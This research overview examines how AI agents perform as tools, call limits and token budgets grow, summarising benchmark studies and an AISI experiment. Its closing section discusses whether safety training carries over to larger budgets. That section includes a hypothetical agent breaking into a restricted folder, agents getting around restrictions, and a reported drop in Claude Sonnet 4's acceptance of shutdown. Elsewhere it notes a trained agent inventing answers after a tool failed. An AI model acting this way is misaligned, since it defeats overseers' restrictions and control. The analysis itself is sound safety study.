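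A model learns of a new tool from a short text in its prompt. A typical example, from Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), names the tool "search", describes it as taking several queries at once and returning the top ten results for each, and gives a list of queries as its only argument. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes how such texts reach the model under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The harness collects the name, description and argument format of every available tool, and the model has only this text and the user's request to go on when it chooses a tool and fills in the arguments.

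The agent must then read the result and recover if the call failed. It can repeat patterns from training when the tool is familiar, but the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) points out that it has to understand the documentation to use a tool it hasn't seen.

Outsiders rarely know which tools a model trained on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the few published figures. Its general tool-use tasks included 1,107 different tools, with an average of about 62 available per task. A model trained on such a variety of tools has probably used ones similar to many that an operator might add.

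### Tools absent from training

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained two copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 12 tools that look up facts about places in Beijing, such as phone numbers, coordinates and ticket prices. Because the training tools are known, it is clear which tools were new at test time. One copy learned by fine-tuning on correct examples, the other by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The researchers then altered the tools. For changes made to one tool at a time, they tried three different tools, and the table gives the range of results.

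| Change at test time | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Random code instead of the tool's name | 60–68% | 79–91% |
| Old name kept, but old use forbidden | 41–57% | 64–74% |
| Medical tools instead of map tools | 59% | 88% |
| Tool returns an error, another could replace it | 46–61% | 54–76% |
| Tool returns an error that names the replacement | 49–65% | 89–90% |
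| Order of the lookups reversed | 40% | 44% |

Forming the call and reading the result were the easy parts. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers altered a keyword in the call format or the layout of the results.

Choosing the right tool was harder, especially for the fine-tuned copy, which had learned during training to rely on familiar names. In one test, the tool for adult ticket prices kept its name but was now described as calculating only service fees. The fine-tuned copy still made 23% of its calls to that tool, compared with 5% for the reinforcement-learning copy and under 2% for the original model.

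In the medical test, the reinforcement-learning copy kept 96% of its accuracy with 12 tools it had never seen, but each had an exact counterpart among the training tools. For instance, the price of a check-up replaced the price of a ticket. The same plans still worked, so these tools were about as easy as unseen tools can be. Reversing the lookups required new plans. Where a training tool found a place's name from its phone number, a test tool found the phone number from the name. Both copies lost about half their accuracy on the reversed lookups and often planned as if the lookups still worked the old way.

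Recovery depended on how helpful the error message was. When no other tool could do the job, the right response was to say so, but the fine-tuned copy did this in only 0.2% of cases. The other copy often acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer, probably because its training rewarded answers and every training task had one. Adding examples with errors and other disturbances to the fine-tuning data, including failures with no workaround, raised the fine-tuned copy's 0.2% to 99.6%.

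An agent may also ignore a useful new tool. Lv and colleagues added shortcuts that did two lookups in one step. Each shortcut made up 4–15% of calls by the copy trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 1% of calls by the fine-tuned copy.

Models with more varied training should do better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12 tools. *GenTool* (2025) reports that performance dropped by 67% when training included only cases similar to the test set. Practice with the new tool also helps. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026), a model that learned to try tools out before using them improved most on the tools least like those in training. A version trained only on correct examples made too many calls to tools that looked familiar. This may be partly because GRPO leads a model to group tool calls mainly by application rather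 than function, as *Toolcompass* (2026) reports. If so, practice at searching a calendar may help little with searching an inbox.

### Longer tool lists for the same task

Measuring the effect of a longer list of tools requires keeping the task the same. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that agents operating a computer did worse on tasks with many available tools. But agents that could use only the screen also did worse on those tasks, so the tasks themselves were harder. Overall, adding tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps.

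A longer tool list uses more tokens and makes it easier for the model to confuse one tool with another. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens to describe, or roughly 950 each. An agent that makes 100 model calls with this list sends 5.5 million tokens of tool descriptions, though providers usually charge less for repeated text. The same paper reports that showing a model 100 tools instead of 10 lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points, but the comparison increased both the length of the list and the number of similar tools, so confusion may not explain the whole drop.

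*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a longer tool list. It gave models either only the relevant tools or 128 tools, with the extras drawn from unrelated fields. With 128 tools, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points when models called tools in the usual way and rose by 5.5 points when they wrote code that called the tools. The test had only 31 items, so neither change is strong evidence of a real effect, but a large loss from length alone looks unlikely for these models. Accuracy fell much more, by an average of 32 points with the longer list, when the tool descriptions were moved into files that the agent had to search.

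Older models had more trouble with long tool lists. When *LongFuncEval* (2025) expanded the list to as much as 120,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost very little accuracy, but Mistral-large lost up to 94%, partly because it invented tool names.

*ToolMATH* (2026) varied how similar the extra tools were to the right ones. Similar tools hurt performance more, particularly on problems with many steps, although the number of steps mattered more than the similarity. This agrees with the finding in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that competing sentences hurt retrieval far more than neutral filler. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) lists several ways a plausible tool can be wrong. An agent might create a calendar event when it should update one, try to update an event without its ID, or confuse a tool that searches emails with one that searches email IDs.

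Showing the model only the tools that best match the request shortens the list, but the search that selects them can confuse similar tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that growing a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Near-duplicates crowded the right tool out of the search results, so the model never saw it.

### Whether agents use a larger allowance

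Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave agents separate limits on web searches and page visits. With a limit of 30 searches per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches on BrowseComp, and its accuracy was 10.5%. With a limit of 50, it averaged 14.0 searches and its accuracy was 12.4%. With a limit of 100, the figures were 14.2 and 12.6%. Only 9% of its runs reached the limit of 30, and under 1% reached 50. Most runs ended with room left in the context window, because the agent had an answer it treated as good enough or had got stuck.

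The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which inserts the number of calls used and remaining after every tool result. At the start of the run, it also gives the agent advice for each stage of the budget, such as sending three to five varied queries at once while at least 70% remains and one narrow query when less than 30% remains. Unlike budget-conditioned training, the tracker requires no change to the model.

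| Task and model | Call limit | Average calls, no tracker | Success, no tracker | Success, with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 6.3 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 6.6 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 46.0 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
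| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 53.6 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

For web search, the limits apply to each tool separately, and the average includes only searches. The coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

The coding results differed from those for web searches. The coding agent was already using 46 of its 50 calls on average, and raising the limit to 70 increased its success rate by 26 points without any tracker. A higher limit helps mainly when the old one was cutting runs short, rather than when the agent was stopping by itself.

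The tracker also seems to work differently in coding and web search. At a limit of 50, it raised coding success by nearly 19 points with almost the same number of calls, probably because the agent finished in time. In web search, the gains were only one to three points, about the size of the variation between runs, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three search benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The study doesn't separate the effect of knowing the remaining budget from that of the advice, so a plain counter might help less.

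To make agents use more of their budget, Liu and colleagues built a harness that checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question. The agent then continues, or starts again with a summary of what went wrong, until the budget runs out. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp to 24.6%. The agent averaged 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, compared with 10 cents for the ordinary agent. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, accuracy was 18.7%.

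Budget internalization may explain the unused calls, but the study can't establish that, because the tool-call limits in these models' training are unknown.

### Predicting how much a task will need

An agent that knows its remaining budget still has to judge whether that budget is enough. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with an internal budget, which covers what the model uses up, mainly tokens, and an external budget, which covers what its actions commit, such as money, time or stock.

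The researchers first recorded a complete run without enforcing a budget. They then replayed it up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible within the budget. For runs that succeeded, a range earned

score = 1 − (width of the range) / (true remaining cost)

if it contained the true cost, and zero otherwise. If a run needed 1,000 more tokens, a prediction of 800 to 1,100 would score 0.7. A prediction of 400 to 1,600 would score zero, because it is too wide to be useful.

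Five models predicted the resources needed for Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), web questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. Skill at a task correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with skill at predicting the resources it would need. On the web questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but its predicted ranges contained the true amount only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time, and its ranges contained the true amount 36.5% of the time. The two abilities aren't entirely separate, since Qwen3-235B had the lowest success rate on all three tasks that measured success, and its ranges were the worst or nearly the worst on each.

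In the warehouse, the agent managed purchases over 24 weeks under limits on money, time and storage. Lin and colleagues compared its predictions with a simple projection of past spending. If an agent has spent $30,000 in 3 of 12 turns, the projection is another $90,000 for the remaining 9. The models' predictions usually beat this projection for storage but not consistently for money.

All the models underestimated their remaining costs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

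Even so, stopping a run at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most, but it also wrongly predicted failure in 6.6% of its estimates on runs that succeeded, compared with 2.2% for Opus. Savings were largest in the warehouse and on software bugs, and close to zero on the short web tasks. If failed runs account for half of an operator's token use, saving 50% of their tokens cuts the total by a quarter. The real saving would be smaller, because the calculation doesn't include the tokens used to make a prediction at every turn.

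Training improved some of these judgements more than others. On Sokoban, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimated ranges contained the amount actually used 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues describe 47% as a cap, but that figure applies to one model on one task and depends on how wide the ranges may be. Training on very wide ranges raised coverage above 90% but made the ranges too imprecise to be much use. The same model reached 56.7% on web questions and 78.5% on warehouse costs. When this model and others were trained on one task and tested on another, they kept only 17% to 36% of their score, so an estimator may need training for each kind of work.

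### When the budget runs out first

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) sets a task in which an agent must plan how to use its budget. The agent has 5 million tokens and ten hours to label between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, which are product listings, pairs of shopping queries and products, or documents that may be AI-written. The budget is too small for a language model to read every item, so the agent has to build something that uses less of it, such as a program or a small trained model.

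Ten models attempted each of the three tasks twice. Of the 60 runs, 21 ended at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. The agents had a tool for checking their remaining budget and had been told that the run would end at the limit. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that used the paid model to label thousands of items, and soon exhausted the budget. Unlike Liu and colleagues' tracker, this setup showed the balance only when the agent checked it. Nobody has tested whether automatic updates would have prevented these failures.

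The researchers repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but without cutting the agents off. Some results improved greatly:

| Model and task | Average score with cutoff | Average score without cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, product attributes | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, product relevance | 0.198 | 0.272 |

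For AI text, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Opus 5 ended up scoring higher than when it judged documents one at a time. However, 48 of the 60 runs with the cutoff, and 47 without it, scored clearly below what the same model achieved one document at a time. Each average comes from two runs, so chance may explain part of the individual gains.

In the other 39 runs, the agent had stopped on its own, and a larger budget would not have fixed its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened a file with millions of items, saw the first 49 and ignored a notice that there were more. It labelled those 49 and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

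### Why tools differ from tokens

Results at smaller token or step budgets give some indication of how an agent will perform with a larger one. A new tool can change performance in ways those results don't predict, because it makes a whole class of actions possible at once. In Liu and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3% of the BrowseComp questions without tools and 10.3% with up to ten searches and ten page visits. Raising both limits to 100 added only another 2.3 percentage points. The trend from 10 to 100 calls would give no indication of how the agent would perform if it also gained access to a paid database that contains the answers.

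Raising an agent's spending limit can improve its results gradually or suddenly. If the agent buys computing time by the hour, its results may improve gradually as the limit rises. If the job depends on a $200 software licence, the agent could do equally poorly in tests at $10, $50 and $100, then succeed at $200. Its results would seem to have plateaued only because none of the tests reached the licence's price. Harmful actions can also become possible suddenly, since an agent that gains permission to send emails can also send the wrong ones.

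## What frontier agents do with very large budgets

Testers have raised token budgets much further than any other limit. The UK's AI Security Institute has run agents with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and at least one agent elsewhere has used a billion. With these budgets, frontier agents solve some tasks that they fail with the usual test budgets. The gain ranges from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The agents' training budgets are undisclosed, so it is unclear whether these gains come from exceeding them or only from exceeding the usual test budgets.

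### How AISI ran the agents

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They ran the models on FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and HealthBench. They also included existing AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

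Agents had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks and 50 or 100 million on the cybersecurity tests. On the main benchmarks, the harness compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and let the agent submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, it prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

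A separate language model ended an attempt if the agent submitted at least three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third of attempts used up the whole budget. Most agents therefore stopped producing new answers long before they ran out of tokens. Where a curve levels off, a harness that pushed the agent towards different ideas might still raise it.

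### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows the average gain between the usual test budget and the largest one. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
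| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points, but the budget rose by only 37%. Relative to the increase in budget, scores rose almost as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro scores are nearly flat even relative to the increase in budget, and HealthBench scores are flat over a 600-fold increase. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is imprecise because it amounts to between one and two problems on a test of only 12.

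AISI reported a much larger gain for software in its July post. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, though AISI doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The figures are compatible because they start from different budgets. Published tests of TerminalBench stop at the equivalent of roughly 1 to 7.3 million tokens, and those of SWE-Bench Pro at 0.5 to 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of each range, so they left out most of the rise that AISI reported.

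The top of the TerminalBench range also comes from a time limit of 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. So many published scores probably understate what the agents could do with more time. Readers often can't check this, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed give no token limit. An operator who stops coding agents at 1 million tokens has much more to gain from a higher limit than one who stops them at 16 million.

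### Best-so-far scoring

Each attempt in the study keeps its best result. If s is the best score the agent reached in an attempt, and κ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, then the attempt's score at budget t is

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an agent submits a correct answer after 2 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one after 4 million. The attempt counts as a success at every budget from 2 million up, although a user who waited for the final answer would get the wrong one. The curve can't fall, even in the condition without feedback, so it can't show a collapse in performance.

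McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by scoring the no-feedback attempts on their first or last submission instead. Scores dropped on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where agents reached a good answer and then made it worse. The SWE-Bench Pro score didn't drop, because agents that found a correct solution kept it. That can be true only of the last submission, since the best result on SWE-Bench Pro was 12.7 points above the first. The study gives no figures for this check, including the size of the HealthBench drop.

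The two benchmarks probably differ because a coding agent can run tests before it replaces its work, whereas the HealthBench agents had no tools and couldn't confirm that a revision was better. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among an agent's submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks, though such a model also makes mistakes.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing further submissions raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The corresponding gains on SWE-Bench Pro were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam therefore depends on an answer key that no customer would have. Without feedback, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 8.3 points instead of the average of 11.9, and even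 that figure is based on the best answer from each attempt.

### What newer models do better

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more consistently or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts.
- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
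- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks.

The next table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. "Cyber exercises" are 71 short security tasks.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
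| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |

Reach improved everywhere, reliability almost everywhere, and efficiency on four of the six. Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so the comparison could hide some savings. The pattern was similar when only tasks that every model could solve were compared, although the saving on the cyber exercises shrank to about 60%.

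These are averages, and according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An operator who upgrades the model and raises the budget at the same time could therefore see some jobs get worse because of the new model rather than the larger budget.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that split the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded.

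| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

Splitting a budget across several attempts helps only if the agent can make progress in each one. Agents that work in a software environment need millions of tokens before ten attempts beat one, while agents that answer questions need far fewer. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, presumably because they make better use of a long run.

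The large gain on HealthBench is probably inflated. An answer there counts as a success if it scores above the median, and the language model grader was erratic. Its scores differed from those of two stronger graders by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because scores are too low as often as they are too high. But the errors don't cancel when one success in ten attempts is enough, since a single generous grade turns a failure into a success and a harsh grade rarely does the reverse. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because its grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

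### Time horizon depends on the budget

Agents can complete some tasks only with a large budget. About 8% of AISI's cyber exercises took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and a few took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

Researchers often summarise such results as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains the calculation. METR times skilled people on each task and runs the agent on it six times. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

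AISI estimates that current frontier agents have an 80% horizon on cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A budget 20 times as large makes the horizon 7 times as long. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.65, and doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by nearly 60%. AISI appears to have calculated the lower figure by counting every run still unfinished at 2.5 million tokens as a failure. An agent told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently and done better.

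The budget also affects how fast agents appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's horizon trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubled every eight months at the smaller budget would double every five months at the larger one.

METR's task set from early 2026 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

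Agents performed much worse on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an agent can't tell a good research idea from a bad one, a larger budget may only let it produce more of both. The HealthBench results are consistent with this, since agents there made good answers worse in later submissions.

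The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The check varied the estimates of human time but not the token budget, which does change the doubling time in AISI's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

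The billion-token run comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks. At an average of 100,000 tokens per call to the model, a billion tokens would amount to 10,000 calls. This compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, and the model may have made progress on a program without finishing it.

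### More spending, or larger tasks

If agents improve mainly by using more tokens, progress could become too expensive to continue. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every use, but someone has to pay for the tokens each time an agent runs.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference*, Ord (2025) divides the improvement from reasoning training into the gain at the same number of tokens and the gain from using more tokens. These were 9 and 15 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond. On a mock version of the AIME, they were 4 and 45, so using more tokens accounted for 92% of the improvement. Ord concedes that the AIME split depends partly on fitting a straight trend line to scores that can't exceed 100%, though a curved line would still leave the first gain much smaller than the second.

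Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objects that spending per task can rise either because the agent costs more relative to a person or because it does larger tasks. Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $3 when a person would charge $100, and its successor completes a ten-hour task for $30 when a person would charge $1,000. Spending has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs 3% as much as a person, so this kind of progress can continue. If the successor needed $300 instead, it would cost 30% as much as a person, and another such step would make the AI three times as expensive as a person.

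Greenblatt suggests in a post for Redwood Research that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so evidence for the argument must come from elsewhere.

Ord's figures also show rising costs under Greenblatt's definition. A person would still need the same time to answer the questions on GPQA and the AIME, so a model that uses more tokens on them costs more relative to a person. But these figures describe the change from ordinary models to reasoning models. The comparison by McFadyen and colleagues is more informative about later progress. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones with the same budget, and on four of six benchmarks they solved tasks with fewer output tokens, so higher spending on the same tasks can't explain the improvement.

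METR's public data also support Greenblatt's view. Successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen as the tasks have grown from minutes to hours. The costs are estimates from token counts and list prices, and the successful runs may be unusually cheap. The share is similar for The Last Ones, where McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per attempt. That is 4% of the $2,000 an expert would charge for the same 20 hours at $100 an hour, although an operator would also have to pay for failed attempts.

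Ord's concern has more force at the largest budgets. AISI's budget works out to 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work at the 2-hour horizon and 3.6 million at the 14-hour horizon. If the price per token stayed the same, the budget nearly tripled relative to the cost of human work. Actual spending rose by less than this, because the budget is a maximum and many tasks use less. But part of the increase in the horizon from 2 to 14 hours seems to come from spending more per hour of human work, not just from attempting longer tasks.

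AISI's general rule doesn't settle the dispute, because it can be read in two ways. The rule relates the tokens a task needs to the time it would take a person, using a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, but AISI doesn't specify which quantity the exponent applies to. If it applies to human time, a task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so the cost relative to a person stays level or falls. If it applies to tokens, the task needs 10 to 27 times as many, so the relative cost stays level or rises. AISI's examples fit the second reading better: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. But these totals probably overstate the cost of long runs, because much of the text is the agent's history, which is sent again with every call and charged at a lower price.

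On balance, the evidence supports Greenblatt on software and cybersecurity agents since 2025, and Ord on the first reasoning models. Larger budgets also don't replace better training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at inference to match the original, a somewhat worse trade-off than in Hex. In MIRI's data, performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period, and models with more training scored higher at any budget.

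### Did laboratories only recently achieve compute extrapolation?

Tillman wrote in November 2026 that labs had begun to master compute extrapolation only in the previous year. He argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from budgets larger than the ones they were trained with.

AISI's results are consistent with this date. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, from May and August 2025, levelled off early, while models released from November 2025 onwards generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On the cyber exercises, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, almost without exception across the ten models.

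The same curves would appear if developers had raised their training budgets. Suppose Opus 4 had trained on tasks of up to 1 million tokens and Opus 4.6 on tasks of up to 10 million. Each could stop improving at its own training limit, and the newer model would still look as if it had learned to extrapolate. AISI's data can't rule this out.

Even a billion-token run doesn't prove that an agent is extrapolating beyond its training. A developer can raise N, the 99% point from which Tillman measures extrapolation, by spending slightly more than 1% of its training compute on very long tasks. In a training run of 100 trillion tokens, 125 problems with eight rollouts of a billion tokens each would use that 1%, if every token took the same compute. A large laboratory might be able to afford this. Most training tasks are probably far smaller, and the longest runs probably do involve extrapolation,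 but this is inferred from the likely cost of training rather than measured.

The harness may also be partly responsible. AISI's main experiment limited the agent to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and compaction kept its context near or below 130,000 tokens. No single call had to be longer than those the model had probably trained on, even when the whole attempt used 10 million tokens. The Reasoning Cache loop had the same advantage, and it helped a small model released before November 2025 without further training. If restarting from a summary is enough for a model to extrapolate, some models could already do so before the period Tillman describes, and the change was partly in the software around them.

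Tillman's date is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, a developer would have to take models from before and after late 2025 and publish how much compute their training tasks used and how well they performed with larger budgets.

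## Whether safe conduct carries over when resources grow

Giving an agent more resources can change how it behaves as well as how much it achieves. Developers train models to be honest, stay within their permissions and refuse harmful requests, but this alignment training takes place under resource limits. An operator who loosens those limits relies on the good behaviour continuing in conditions the developer may never have checked.

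### The argument from untested options

The case for doubting that it will continue has four steps:

1. Training can correct only the behaviour that occurs in it.
2. Tight limits keep some harmful actions from occurring, because the agent can't carry them out or because they would use up too much of its budget.
3. Looser limits make some of these actions possible or worthwhile.
4. Good behaviour under tight limits therefore doesn't show that the agent will behave well under loose ones.

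Suppose an agent trains with 50 steps per task, and the answers to its tasks are in a restricted folder that takes 200 steps to break into. One model leaves the folder alone because it is off limits, and another does so because it doesn't have enough steps to break in. Both earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour the first. With 500 steps in deployment, the second model breaks in. Even if breaking in took only 40 steps, the second model might not do it in training, since it would have 10 steps left for everything else.

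Whether safe conduct carries over also depends on the size of the change. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from familiar angles, is only slightly outside the training data, as are most evaluations of AI models. A wooden fork with two tines in strange lighting is much further outside it, as is a chatbot put in charge of the world. Raising an agent's step limit from 50 to 60 is a small change, while giving it access to a bank account for the first time could be a large one.

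The main reply is that training shapes general dispositions rather than giving a model a list of permitted actions. Those dispositions also apply to actions the model has never had the chance to take, just as an honest employee doesn't need separate training for each new key they are given. Skills carry over at least partly to unfamiliar tools, so it would be odd if good conduct never did.

But an agent can notice and correct mistakes of skill more easily than mistakes of conduct. When its code is wrong, a test fails and it can fix the code, but reading a file it should have left alone may cause no error.

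Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide some support for both sides. They trained models on documents about the values the models should have, then gave them ordinary alignment training on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. So the same good behaviour in training can lead to different conduct elsewhere, as the argument assumes, but developers have some influence over that conduct.

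To find out whether a particular agent's safe conduct carries over, an experimenter would need to know its training limit and run it on the same tasks below and above that limit. Some harmful options should be available in every run, and others only above the limit. The argument predicts that the agent will avoid the first kind but take some of the second. If it avoids both, its safe conduct has carried over. The experiment would have to test steps, tools and permissions separately, because an agent might handle extra steps well and a new permission badly.

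### Three ways extra resources can lead to harm

An agent with more resources can do more harm even if its aims stay the same. In the folder example, the second model was always willing to break in but needed the extra steps to do it. Suppose an agent tries to get around a restriction in 2% of its runs at any budget. If 10% of these attempts succeed with a small budget and 50% with a large one, the share of runs that end in harm rises from 0.2% to 1%.

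Longer runs also give a rare mistake more chances to happen, even if the agent stays equally careful throughout. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally taking a harmful action at each step, the chance of at least one such accident is about 0.5% in a run of 50 steps and 39% in a run of 5,000.

The third possibility is that the agent starts to pursue a different goal. It might treat an intermediate goal as its real one, or adopt a goal from text it reads during the task. Then the share of runs with an attempt goes up, not just the share of attempts that succeed. Gema and colleagues found that after longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 less often accepted being turned off, which would be an example if what the model wrote reflected what it would do.

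Telling these causes apart requires a record of failed attempts and of how many opportunities the agent had, not just a count of harmful outcomes. The remedies also differ. Restricting permissions helps when a capable agent has a bad plan, and shortening the run reduces accidents, but an agent whose goal has changed may need a fresh start or different training.

### Alignment training that carried over, and some that didn't

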